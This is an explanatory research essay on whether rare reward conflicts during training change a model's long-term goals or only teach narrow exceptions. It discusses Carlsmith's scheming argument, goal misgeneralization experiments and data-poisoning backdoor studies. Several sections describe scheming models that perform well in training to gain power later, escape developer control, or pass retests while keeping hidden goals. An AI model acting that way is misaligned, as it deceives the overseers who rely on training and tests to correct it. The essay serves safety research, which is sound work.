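# Context-specific patches versus general goal change from rare training conflicts

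## What a rare reward conflict could teach a model

Developers train an AI model by letting it act, scoring the results, and adjusting it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score covers only a limited period, but the model may still develop a goal that concerns outcomes after that period. Pursuing this goal will occasionally lower its score, and training will then push against the goal. AI safety researchers do not yet know what a capable model would learn from a few such conflicts. The goal might weaken in all situations, or the model might learn to recognise the conflicts and behave differently only when they occur.

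### The coin collector

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, describes an agent whose developer rewards it for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. The agent might acquire the goal "get coins in these ten minutes" or the goal "get coins over all time". (Having a goal here only means making choices that steer towards some outcome across many situations.) In ordinary runs, either goal leads the agent to pick up coins as fast as possible, so the reward is the same. Then the developer offers a trade of fewer coins now for more coins after the ten minutes are up. An agent that wants coins over all time accepts the trade and loses reward, so training adjusts it.

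A neural network computes its choices using a very large set of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts by gradient descent. After each batch of runs, the algorithm calculates which small change to each parameter would have raised the reward, shifts all the parameters slightly in that direction, and repeats. (The common version, stochastic gradient descent or SGD, uses random samples of the data.) The algorithm changes whatever parameters contributed to accepting the trade. It doesn't edit goals directly, so any change in the agent's goal is a by-product.

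Whether the agent loses anything by the trade depends on when the reward stops. Carlsmith defines an episode, roughly, as the period after an action over which training rewards or penalises that action's consequences. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, no episode can exceed six months, because no update responds to anything after that date. The coin agent's episode lasts ten minutes.

Developers also use the word loosely for any natural unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, and the loose sense can mislead. Carlsmith describes a dilemma in which an agent can take 1 unit of reward for itself each day or pass 10 units to the next day's agent. In similar tests by Krueger and colleagues (2020), simple policy-gradient methods, which reinforce whatever actions earned reward that day, learned to be selfish. Some agents using Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate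 of the reward each action brings, learned to cooperate almost 90% of the time, although the algorithm nominally ignored reward on later days. So a developer can be wrong about what training encourages. If the later coins somehow feed back into the coin agent's updates, training may not penalize the trade.

A beyond-episode goal concerns outcomes after the episode. A model's goal horizon is how far into the future its goals extend, though it is uncertain whether models represent time in anything like minutes or years. A reward conflict is a training situation in which pursuing a beyond-episode goal lowers the model's reward on the episode. The coin trade is a reward conflict if the episode is those ten minutes.

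### Training the long goal out

A model could acquire a beyond-episode goal even if nothing rewards it, Carlsmith argues, mainly because goals do not have time limits by default. A model that has five minutes to solve a mathematics problem may simply care that the problem gets solved, and that goal does not end after five minutes. A year after the report, Carlsmith cited experiments on Claude 3 Opus, a language model from Anthropic, as evidence for this. Anthropic had trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and in the experiments it acted to protect its refusals in future conversations as well as in the current one.

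Training does exert some pressure the other way. Carlsmith imagines the mathematics model spending its five minutes on a letter urging the world to solve the problem within the next century, because it calculates that this gives better odds than working on the problem now. The model earns no reward, and training penalises this behaviour. But training penalises the goal only when it leads the model to give up reward. If a coin agent is willing to make a trade but is never offered it, the willingness loses it nothing apart from any effort it wastes planning for later coins.

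Developers can therefore create the missing situations through adversarial training, offering the coin agent the trade and penalising it for accepting. Carlsmith sees real grounds for optimism if developers do this before the model has situational awareness, meaning knowledge that it is an AI model and of whether it is in training, a test or real use. Until then, the agent just goes for the later coins, and training can act on the goal behind that choice. Once the agent has situational awareness, it might turn the trade down strategically to keep its goal.

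Carlsmith's doubts concern the strength of the training pressure and the coverage of the examples. He uses "slack" to mean the room training leaves for behaviour that earns less than the maximum reward the model could get. When slack is high, an agent that wants coins over all time can survive training even though it sometimes loses a little reward. Poor coverage is a problem even when slack is low. Suppose a developer rewards an agent for collecting gold coins in a world where coins are the only gold objects. An agent that collects gold things in general will score perfectly. Training can penalise it only on an input that separates the two goals, such as a gold cupcake that is easier to reach than any coin.

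*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proves that slack in training can let a proxy goal survive rare conflicts. The paper defines a proxy goal as one that usually recommends the same behaviour as the intended goal but sometimes conflicts with it. Let α be the share of training situations where the two goals conflict, and scale the total reward in each situation to run from 0 to 1. An agent that follows the proxy in these situations and behaves perfectly in all others loses at most α on average. If training has slack ε, meaning that it accepts any agent whose average reward is within ε of the best possible, then it accepts this agent whenever α ≤ ε. For example, if two in every thousand episodes contain a conflict, the agent loses at most 0.002 on average. The theorem does not show that a proxy goal will probably survive, because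 it assumes nothing about which of the acceptable agents training tends to find.

Their experiments suggest that proxy goals often survive rare conflicts, at least in small agents that learn from scratch. In one environment, a simulated mouse searches mazes for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner, so going to the corner is a proxy for going to the cheese. Under standard training, the mouse kept heading for the corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the training mazes. The threshold was similar in a task with keys and chests, but only about 1% in a third environment. Training methods that focus on the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result did better. In the corner environment, all of them produced mice that went to the cheese when it was elsewhere in only 1% of the mazes. These methods resemble an automated version of Carlsmith's adversarial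 training. They depend on finding or generating situations where the proxy and the intended goal conflict, and on the reward being correct in those situations.

Those conditions are hard to meet with real models. Carlsmith, in *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, a later chapter of the same report, calls the first the most important obstacle, because developers may be unable to think of all the beyond-episode goals that correlate well with reward, and so may never stage the conflicts that would expose them. Timing is another obstacle, because developers may not know when a model becomes situationally aware. A language model that has read much of the internet already has most of the relevant knowledge about AI, which could leave little time for adversarial training before that point. This worry has grown since 2023. In the Claude 3 Opus experiments, a model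 already in public use reasoned about its own training once researchers had described that training to it. A beyond-episode goal might also form late, after the conflicts are over.

### From a corrected choice to a corrected goal

David Wheaton makes a more hopeful argument in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*. "Deceptive alignment" is close to what Carlsmith calls scheming, which means performing well in training to gain power later for the sake of another goal. Wheaton thinks pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, will already have given the model usable concepts of following directions and respecting ethical limits. Some later training examples will then separate the intended goal from a proxy. He calls these "differential adversarial examples" because a non-deceptive model acts differently on them depending on which goal it has. The coin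 trade is one. On each such example the proxy earns less reward, and the easy fix for gradient descent is to point the model at the concept of the intended goal it already has.

Wheaton adds that the story about deception requires training examples on which the model's goal differs from the intended one. Without them, a model that behaves well only to avoid correction would have nothing to hide. So he argues that if the model understands the intended goal well before it acquires long-term goals, these examples have time to correct its goal before it could start to deceive anyone.

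A model with something to hide must differ from the intended goal somewhere in training, but this could happen in only one episode in a hundred thousand. Gradient descent then makes a particular choice less likely in a particular situation. Wheaton's larger assumption is that this update changes a goal the model uses in every situation, so that correcting the choice corrects the goal. If the update instead changes a link between some feature of the example and a response, the agent handles the next trade correctly and is otherwise unchanged. Even a model with a good concept of the intended goal may not adopt it, because the model can use that concept to predict what its developers want while choosing its actions on some other basis.

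Conflict training can itself produce a proxy that matches the intended goal across diverse training, which Wheaton finds hard to imagine. "Get coins over all time, except when someone offers a trade" fits every ordinary run and every trade the agent has ever met. This goal looks contrived in English, but whether it is unnatural for gradient descent to learn is an empirical question, and Wheaton argues from how gradients work rather than from experiments on this point.

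### Two lessons that fit the same training

The exception about trades is a context-specific patch, which changes behaviour only where the model recognises certain cues. A cue is any feature of the input, such as its wording, format or subject, that switches on a learned behaviour. A general goal change is a change in what the model pursues that also shows in conflicts unlike those it trained on. For the coin agent, this could mean that it now pursues only coins within the ten minutes.

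Training may do little to distinguish a context-specific patch from a general goal change. Suppose that in every training trade, a banker appears and offers three coins now or ten after the ten minutes are up. The developer penalises the agent until it reliably takes the three.

| Situation | Before the conflicts | With a context-specific patch | With a general goal change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary episode: coins lie around, no trade | Collects coins | Collects coins | Collects coins |
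| Training conflict: the banker offers three coins now or ten later | Takes ten later | Takes three now | Takes three now |
| New conflict: the agent can spend the episode digging a mine that yields coins only afterwards | Digs | Digs | Collects coins |

The last two columns agree in every situation that occurs in training. If D is the set of all ordinary episodes and training conflicts, the patched agent and the generally changed agent earn equal reward on every member of D. More pressure to maximise reward on D therefore cannot favour either agent, and neither can repeating the banker case. The two agents behave differently only on conflicts outside D.

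Something other than reward must then determine what the model learns. Langosco and colleagues (2021) made the same point about proxy goals in general in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They argued that when a proxy also fits the training data, the outcome depends mostly on inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training algorithm to settle on some solutions over others that fit equally well. Explaining what rare conflicts teach a model therefore requires explaining those biases.

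Patches also differ in breadth. The cue might be the banker, any spoken offer, or any explicit choice between an amount now and an amount later. As the cue widens, the patched agent passes more new conflicts, and an agent whose cue covered every possible conflict would behave exactly like one that had stopped caring about later coins. The mouse experiments show some of this gradation. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the walls of a maze fixed and moved the cheese around, agents that had trained on more separating mazes, or with the more advanced methods, reached the cheese in a larger share of positions. An agent could learn the lesson for some positions and not for others. However, those tests all stayed within one family of mazes, so they provide little evidence about conflicts of a different kind, such as the coin agent's mine.

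### Why scheming depends on which lesson the model learns

A schemer has to care about something after the episode, or it would gain nothing by behaving well now to get power later. On Carlsmith's account, its goal must also be ambitious enough to make the effort worthwhile. An agent that wanted coins for only one hour after the episode, for example, would have little use for a long campaign to gain power. A general change that confined the agent's concern to the episode would remove the first of these requirements for scheming.

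After a patch, the agent handles bankers properly but still wants coins over all time. If it later becomes situationally aware, that wish can give it a reason to perform well in training until it is free to act. The opportunities that matter most to such an agent, such as a chance to escape its developers' control, are conflicts unlike any it trained on. Developers can stage imitations of them, but as Carlsmith notes, they cannot run a controlled test in which the model really is beyond their control.

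The patch also makes retesting misleading, because a developer who retests the agent with bankers will see perfect behaviour and may conclude that the long-term goal has gone. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed, situationally aware model, somewhat above human level, produced by standard training on varied, long tasks. He suggested that more intensive adversarial training before the model becomes situationally aware might lower that chance. But if the conflicts in that training leave only patches, a developer could complete it, see penalised choices fall steadily, and still have an agent that would spend its ten minutes digging the mine.

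## How much training signal a few conflict episodes carry

The coin agent can learn only from the trades it encounters, and there may be very few. If one episode in a thousand contains a trade, the other 999 may or may not outweigh its effect on the agent, depending on what they train the agent to do.

### Why a rare conflict can still matter

Gradient descent adds together the adjustments from every episode in a batch. An agent that already collects coins well has little to improve in an ordinary episode, so the adjustments from those episodes are small, or they point in different directions and mostly cancel. The adjustments from trades the agent gets wrong all point the same way, so they add up. On this reasoning, the number of conflicts matters more than their share of training. A hundred trades give roughly the same total push whether they are mixed with 1,000 or 100,000 ordinary episodes,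 as long as the ordinary episodes have no net effect on how the agent handles trades.

Ordinary episodes can keep rewarding the habit that the trades penalise, and if the trades stop early, later training can gradually undo their effect. A conflict may also carry little information, and how much it carries depends heavily on the training method.

### Showing the answer or waiting for the model to try it

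In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies the desired answer and training makes that answer more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and receives only a score for each. Training makes the high-scoring answers more probable, so it cannot directly reinforce an answer the model never tries.

Reinforcement learning gives a much weaker training signal than supervised training when the agent rarely chooses the rewarded option. Let q be the probability that the coin agent takes three coins now, which earns reward, rather than ten later. The network sets q through an internal score z, with q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Supervised training increases ln q, which rises with z at the rate 1 − q. Reinforcement learning increases the expected reward. If the rewarded option earns 1 and the other earns 0, the expected reward is q, which rises with z at the rate q(1 − q).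 At q = 0.01, where the agent most needs correcting, the rate is 0.99 for supervised training and 0.0099 for reinforcement learning, a hundredfold difference.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of this in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. For an input x, let V(x) be the model's expected reward and σ(x) the standard deviation of its reward across attempts. The gradient of V(x) has size at most 6Lγ · σ(x)^(2/3), where L is the output length and γ measures how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. If all the likely attempts earn about the same reward, the gradient is close to zero, even when that reward is poor. The researchers expect this when a developer tries to reverse an existing behaviour. A reward conflict is one such case. Adam, the standard optimiser, does not solve the problem because it rescales the update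 for a whole batch, so an input with almost no gradient still contributes almost nothing compared with the others.

A few supervised examples can restore the signal. Razin and colleagues found that, on some datasets, a short supervised stage on 1% of the inputs let reinforcement learning reach 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) similarly mixes a small number of worked solutions into reinforcement learning on hard mathematics problems, where a batch without a correct answer gives the model no training signal. A developer whose agent always accepts the trade could likewise train it on a few examples of refusal before starting reinforcement learning.

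### A hundred conflicts among 100,000 prompts

Many developers now train language models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes a group of attempts at each prompt, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose a training run has 100,000 prompts, one in 1,000 contains a conflict, and the model attempts each prompt eight times. The run contains 100 conflict groups, with 800 attempts in total.

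If one attempt out of eight takes the three coins, the group's average reward is 1/8. That attempt's reward is 7/8 above the average and each of the others is 1/8 below it, so the update makes taking the three coins more likely. If all eight attempts make the same choice, every reward equals the average and the group gives no signal about the trade. If each attempt takes the three coins with probability q, all eight take them with probability q^8 and none do with probability (1 − q)^8. The group therefore gives a signal with probability 1 − q^8 − (1 − q)^8.

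| Chance of taking the rewarded option (q) | Expected rewarded attempts out of 800 | Expected informative groups out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.01 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.12 | 96 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 99 |
| 0.9 | 720 | 57 |
| 0.99 | 792 | 8 |

The same 100 conflicts can thus provide a substantial training signal or almost none, depending on how often the agent takes the three coins. An agent that takes them in 12% of attempts gets about 64 informative groups, while one that takes them in 0.1% of attempts will probably get none or one.

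These figures assume a fixed q, but q changes during training. If a few early successes raise it from 0.01 to 0.05, the share of informative groups rises from 8% to about 34%, and learning speeds up. The signal fades again once the agent nearly always takes the three coins, whichever lesson it has learned.

The calculation also assumes that only the choice affects the reward. In a long task, luck and skill affect it too. If they add independent random variation with a standard deviation of s, a comparison of the two choices across 64 mixed groups at q = 0.12 has a random error of very roughly 0.12s. A reward difference of s between the choices would stand out, but a difference of 0.05s would be hard to distinguish from chance. Conflicts that are rare and have little effect on reward may therefore provide very little training signal, even when the model tries both options.

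### How many successes a model needs

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how many informative groups it takes to establish a rarely tried behaviour in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained small language models from scratch on 9 million text puzzles in which, for example, a key usually opens a chest. In about one case in twenty, the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. A failed attempt looks the same whether or not the lock has changed, but after two failures the hammer is more likely to work. They controlled how often the original puzzles showed a player switching tools in time, then trained the models further with GRPO. Before each run, they calculated the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win.

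This number predicted the outcome well across 400 runs. The model had a 50% chance of learning to switch with about 35 expected groups, about a 10% chance with 10, and a 90% chance with 80. If the same curve held for the coin agent, it would have roughly an 80% chance of learning to take the three coins with 64 informative groups, and about a 7% chance with 8. But there is no reason to expect the same threshold, since even in the puzzles, a run needed two to three times as many groups with a lower learning rate or a simpler optimiser.

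In 90 runs, the original games had shown the timely switch to the hammer in at most 1 in 232 of the relevant decisions, and none of these models learned it. The key usually worked, so reinforcement learning kept strengthening its use, and the small probability of trying the hammer fell by a quarter to a half. Ordinary episodes could similarly strengthen whatever habits lead the coin agent to accept trades. With four or eight times as much training, however, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level learned to switch to the hammer.

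How a developer divides attempts among problems also affects whether training succeeds. With about 100,000 attempts per run, 9 of 10 runs succeeded using groups of four, but only 1 of 10 did using groups of 256 on 400 problems. A second success in a group adds little to the first. When the researchers showed those 400 problems eight times each, all 10 runs succeeded. A developer with only a hundred trades may therefore do better to repeat them during training than to collect many more attempts at each in a single pass.

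In the 210 runs that varied how rare the switch was, the model learned to switch for none of the nine tested rules in 138 runs, all nine in 53, and only some in 19. One model never tried the new tool on a particular rule during training, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Here, sparse successes changed behavior beyond the situations in which they occurred. However, in all nine rules the usual tool fails and the other one works, while the banker's offer and the coin agent's mine have much less in common on the surface. The models were also tiny, with at most 85 million parameters.

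### Reinforcement learning from one example

Larger pretrained models can improve greatly from training on a single problem. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in separate runs, each on one mathematics problem. Training on the best problem raised its accuracy on a 500-question mathematics test from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same accuracy as training on about 1,200 problems.

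The researchers filled each batch with 128 copies of the single example and sampled eight attempts at each copy, for 1,024 attempts per step. The longest runs lasted about 2,000 steps, or around two million attempts each. The coin agent in the worked example makes 800 attempts at conflicts in its whole run.

The model could also nearly solve the problem already. In one of the most effective examples, the task is to find the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail, and the answer key gives 12.8. Before training, the model gave that answer in about 6% of its attempts and the more accurate 12.7 in most of the others. At a 6% success rate, about 50 of the 128 groups in the first step would be mixed, more than the coin agent would get from all 100 of its conflicts at the same rate. Two examples on which the model almost never earned a reward, one with a wrong answer key and one that was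 too hard, raised its test score by only 18 and 9 points, while most of the others raised it by around 30 points or more.

Training on one geometry problem also improved the model's algebra, and its scores in other fields kept rising long after it had mastered the training problem. Some of that later gain came from a separate term in the training objective that encourages varied output, which gave the model something to learn from after it stopped making mistakes. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) extends the approach beyond mathematics, improving a model in several disciplines with one sample chosen for its reasoning structure.

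Much of the improvement probably came from abilities or habits the model already had rather than from new reasoning. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the model just for giving an answer in a readable format, right or wrong, its accuracy still rose by about 29 points. A single example therefore seems able to bring out a broad ability or habit. That would favour a general goal change if the model already had a disposition to care only about the episode that was as easy to bring out, but mathematics training gives no evidence about whether models have one. The experiment also doesn't test the effect of an example that is rare within a larger mixture, because the one example was the entire training set.

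### The 250 poisoned documents

Research on data poisoning does test rare examples within a mixture, and on a much larger scale. In a poisoning attack, someone slips documents into a model's training data to give it a hidden behaviour, usually one that appears only after a particular trigger phrase. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data, each containing ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish.

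Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when their training data included 250 poisoned documents, but none did with 100. The poison worked just as well on the largest models, even though they were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens (word fragments). The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and again, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples required.

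This is strong evidence that a small share of training can change a model. It fits the earlier reasoning about neutral episodes, since clean text without the trigger does not penalize the triggered behaviour. The scheduling of conflict episodes may also matter. The attack needed more poisoned samples in total when many were packed into the same batch, possibly because the model needs a certain number of separate updates. Continued training on clean data alone slowly weakened the triggered behaviour, so the effects of a burst of conflict training near the start of a run might also fade.

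The poisoning result shows that a few examples can teach a context-specific patch, but not that they can cause a general change. The attack aims for a behaviour that appears only after the trigger, and the training data teaches that distinction. In the fine-tuning experiments, every harmful question with the trigger had a counterpart without it, paired with a refusal. The finished models still refused when the trigger was missing or replaced by a similar phrase. They also learned from supervised text that spelled out the response. Reinforcement learning on 250 conflicts would teach much less if the model seldom took the rewarded option.

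Later work shows that the number of examples needed varies with the model and the behaviour. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) used a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on to the network, with 3 to 50 poisoned examples. A 7-billion-parameter model learned the triggered behaviour from fewer examples than a 1.5-billion-parameter one, so more capable models may need fewer conflicts to learn an exception.

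A harder behaviour can need far more than 250 documents. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes attempts to plant triggered agentic behaviour that would persist through several later stages of training. With 2,500 or 50,000 poisoned documents, the trigger worked on at most 1.4% of prompts, even with 32 attempts per prompt. When poison made up 0.1% of the data, it worked on 20%. The low-dose results come from one training run per setting, and they do not separate the difficulty of the behaviour from the effect of the later training. Still, developers clearly cannot assume that the figure of 250 carries over to conflicts about long-term goals.

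### Moving the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports an early experiment that is the closest direct test of rare conflicts. The experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and runs past obstacles to reach a coin. In the standard training levels, the coin is always at the right end. An agent trained only on these levels learned to run to the right, and when the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran to the end without collecting it.

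The researchers then trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in varying shares of the levels. Moving it in just 2% of them made agents go for the coin much more often in new levels, and larger shares helped more. The researchers tested no shares between zero and 2%, so the experiment does not show how small an effective share can be. Even 2% gave the agents substantial experience with moved coins. They trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, so about 2,000 levels had a moved coin, and the agents spent about 4 million steps in them.

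An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so a raw success rate can be misleading. In one replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that had never seen a moved coin collected it in 59% of 50,000 test levels. That was less than four percentage points above the baseline, and the difference may only reflect skill at avoiding hazards.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, varied how far the coin moved. Agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level later found coins anywhere in it, so they generalized from fairly narrow variation. But Langosco and colleagues got a less encouraging result in a maze, where they placed cheese at random within a region in one corner. The agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

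The mouse experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues covered the untested range below 2%, with shares down to 0.001%. In the corner environment, where standard training needed a share of about 10% to teach the mice to go to the cheese, they trained for 200 million steps. At a 1% share, about 2 million of those steps were in mazes that separated the cheese from the corner. Even with that much experience, which is large compared with the poisoning work, the mice still went to the corner.

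The poisoning and maze experiments differ in many ways, including the type of network and the use of supervised text, so no single cause explains their different results. What the rest of training rewarded probably contributed. Clean documents did not discourage the response to the trigger, whereas ordinary mazes kept rewarding mice for heading to the corner. If this is right, a few hundred conflicts could be plenty to teach the coin agent an exception about bankers but far too few to overturn a long-term goal that still earns full reward in every ordinary episode.

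Developers can get more training signal from rare conflicts without finding many more of them. The methods that Abdel Sadek and colleagues found more effective than standard training store the mazes where the agent's reward falls furthest short of the best achievable, and train on them repeatedly. The strongest version also made altered copies of those mazes and calculated the best achievable reward exactly. Its agents went to the cheese at every nonzero share of separating mazes tested. When the method had to estimate the best reward from the agent's own past attempts, it failed in the environment with keys and chests. Agents there seldom found a good result in the separating mazes, and without one the method can overlook those mazes.

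## How gradient descent divides a lesson between a general setting and a context cue

If the coin agent gets a usable training signal from its conflicts, each update changes some parameters that affect how it weighs sooner and later coins everywhere, and others that matter only when a banker is present. Gradient descent adjusts both kinds at the same time, so the agent will usually learn a mixture of a general goal change and a context-specific patch.

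### A model with two parameters

A small linear model illustrates what determines the mixture, though it does not describe any real network. Let z be the log-odds that the agent takes the sooner reward, which makes the probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Before the conflicts, z is −2, a 12% chance. Training has to raise z by 4 in the banker trades, to +2, an 88% chance.

Two parameters, both starting at zero, can raise z. The general setting b adds to z in every conflict. The weight u adds su, where s is the strength of the banker cue, but only when the banker appears. Training minimises the squared error ½(b + su − 4)².

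Write r = 4 − b − su for the part of the rise that is still missing. Each step of gradient descent changes b in proportion to r and u in proportion to sr. Since u always moves s times as far as b, and both start at zero, u = sb throughout training. Substituting this into b + su = 4 gives b(1 + s²) = 4, so

b = 4/(1 + s²).

The cue's strength is squared because a stronger cue makes its weight change faster and makes each unit of that change affect the choice more.

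Many other pairs of values fit the trades equally well. A pure general change has b = 4 and u = 0, and a pure patch has b = 0 and u = 4/s. Gradient descent from zero reaches the pair with the smallest b² + u², known as the minimum-norm solution. On a graph of b against u, the perfect fits form a straight line, and gradient descent moves from the origin to the nearest point on it.

When the agent faces a conflict without the banker, such as the chance to dig a mine, its log-odds of taking the sooner reward are −2 + b. If s = 1, then b = 2 and the agent takes the sooner reward 50% of the time. If s = 3, then b = 0.4 and it does so about 17% of the time, barely more than before training. With a banker present, it takes the sooner reward 88% of the time in both cases.

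Repeating the banker trade does not change these results, because it multiplies both updates by the same factor. If the gradient of the training loss never reached zero, repetition would eventually have some effect. But if s = 3, z in the banker trades must rise by 20 before b reaches 2. By then, the agent would accept the banker's later coins about once in 66 million offers, and it would still choose the mine half the time.

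### More kinds of conflict

Different conflicts can favour the general setting. Suppose there are k kinds of conflict, each with its own cue of strength s and its own weight. A conflict of any kind changes b, but only conflicts of one kind change that kind's weight. If the kinds are equally common, b moves in proportion to kr while each cue weight moves in proportion to sr. Each cue weight therefore equals sb/k, and the condition for a perfect fit becomes b + s²b/k = 4. Solving for b gives

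b = 4k/(s² + k).

With s = 3, nine kinds of conflict give b = 2 and a 50% chance that the agent takes the sooner reward in an unmarked conflict. With 81 kinds, b = 3.6 and the chance is about 83%. The general setting supplies half the rise when k = s², so if the cue is twice as strong, reaching that point takes four times as many kinds. The total number of conflicts does not appear in the formula, so an agent whose 810 conflicts all involved bankers would remain at 17%, while one that met ten conflicts of each of 81 kinds would reach 83%.

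However, the kinds must not share a cue of their own. Suppose every training conflict also looks like a staged test, and this shared feature has strength t. Its weight grows with every conflict, as b does, and the same derivation gives b = 4k/(k(1 + t²) + s²). b stays below 4/(1 + t²) no matter how large k becomes. If s and t are both 3, even 81 kinds leave the agent at about 17% in a conflict that does not look like a test. A developer who writes 81 versions of the banker's speech may gain very little.

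### What the linear model leaves out

The formulas assume that gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest sum of squares, which it does not do in all networks. Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, describe a simple two-layer network in which the solution depends on the size of the initial weights. Large initial weights lead to the smallest sum of squares, while small ones lead to the smallest sum of absolute values, which concentrates the change in a few features.

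In the illustration, the sum of absolute values is b + k(4 − b)/s. It rises with b when k < s and falls with b when k > s. So if s = 3, one or two kinds of conflict produce a pure patch, and four or more produce a complete general change.

The split also depends on the optimiser. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified version of Adam that moves each parameter by the same amount whatever the size of its gradient. In the illustration, this optimiser gives b = 4/(1 + s) if every batch contains all the kinds, so variety has no effect. If each batch contains only one kind, b moves k times as often as any one cue weight, and b = 4k/(k + s).

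| How training divides the lesson (s = 3) | 1 kind | 9 kinds | 81 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sum of squares | 17% | 50% | 83% |
| Smallest sum of absolute values | 12% | 88% | 88% |
| Equal steps, all kinds in every batch | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| Equal steps, one kind per batch | 27% | 73% | 86% |

Each entry is the chance that the agent takes the sooner reward in an unmarked conflict. Variety helps under three of the four rules, but the amount needed differs so much between rules that the figures of nine and 81 kinds should not be used to plan training.

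The model also treats the strength of each feature as given, whereas a pretrained network has features of very different strengths. Lippl and Lindsey derive a penalty that fine-tuning implicitly minimises in their simplest network. For small changes, the penalty for using a feature is roughly the square of the change divided by the feature's size after pre-training. Fine-tuning therefore tends to reuse features that are already well developed. If pre-training has given a network a strong general sense of how much later outcomes matter, conflicts will tend to change that sense. If it has given the network a strong ability to recognise tests, conflicts will tend to attach the new behaviour to tests.

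Which of these features is stronger is an empirical question. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises research suggesting that broad solutions can be more stable than narrow ones and reach a lower loss. The illustration also assumes a single setting b, but a model could have several separate horizons. Reward-seeking is another general disposition that, like b, would fit many varied conflicts.

### What the ordinary episodes teach

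So far we have assumed that ordinary episodes do not affect b. Now suppose that some of them contain unmarked choices in which waiting for the later outcome earns the reward. Keeping the log-odds at −2 for those choices requires b to be zero. Training can fit both these choices and the training conflicts by giving each cue the full weight of 4/s. The agent then takes the sooner reward 88% of the time in the training conflicts and 12% of the time everywhere else.

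Adding more kinds of conflict would not prevent this, because each new cue can account for the whole increase for its own kind. A weak opposing signal also produces the same result as a strong one if training runs long enough. The fine-tuning experiments on data poisoning had this structure, and the models learned a clean exception.

Developers also often penalise a model for moving away from its earlier version. If the penalty applies to the parameters, b and the cue weights shrink together and their ratio stays the same. In reinforcement learning for language models, developers more commonly penalise changes in the output. If ordinary episodes include choices that depend on b, this penalty pushes b back towards zero, as opposing rewards would. Otherwise, changing b does not alter the output in those episodes, so the penalty there has no effect on b.

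For the coin agent, the neutral case fits best, since its ordinary episodes reward both goals equally. These episodes may even push slightly towards the shorter goal. Carlsmith points out that a model with a beyond-episode goal will often waste some effort, and that training penalises this waste unless the goal also gives the model a strategic reason to perform well. Ordinary episodes outnumber conflicts 999 to 1, so even if the push from each were only a thousandth as strong as the push from a conflict, their total effect would be about as large as that of the conflicts.

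Opposing pressure seems more likely for a general-purpose language model. Its graders reward code that will be easy to maintain next year and financial advice that looks decades ahead. The reward arrives within the episode, so a model could earn it with goals limited to the episode. But if the same internal setting produces both far-sighted advice and concern for what happens after the episode, ordinary training will keep restoring that setting, and the conflicts will mostly produce a context-specific patch. Carlsmith describes another source of opposing pressure. If a situationally aware model falls short of the maximum reward, gradient descent might give it a beyond-episode goal because that goal would improve its performance in training.

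No experiment has measured how these pressures balance for goal horizons. Ordinary training is probably close to neutral toward the general change in narrow agents, and at least partly opposes it in assistants that are rewarded for foresight. If so, a wide variety of conflicts would help less with assistants than the formula implies.

### Exceptions that large networks memorise

Ordinary data can preserve an old rule even if nothing in it rewards the old rule over the new one. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this with image classifiers in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. One task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds in composite images, where most waterbirds appeared against water and most landbirds against land. Another was to identify blond hair in a dataset with few blond men. Background and gender were shortcuts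 that worked for most images.

The researchers gave the rare groups extra weight so that each group counted equally. In the hair task, the smallest network made some errors on its training images and misclassified 25.6% of new images from the worst-affected group. Much larger networks made no training errors but misclassified more than 60% of new images from the worst group. They had memorised the rare training images and continued to use the shortcut on everything else.

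Sagawa and colleagues explain this by comparing how many examples a network must memorise under each solution. A network that relies on the shortcut must memorise only the rare examples where the shortcut fails. The intended feature works for every group, but if it is noisier than the shortcut, a network that relies on it must memorise some fraction of all the examples. Memorising an example adds to the norm of the weights, so when exceptions are rare, the shortcut gives the smaller total norm.

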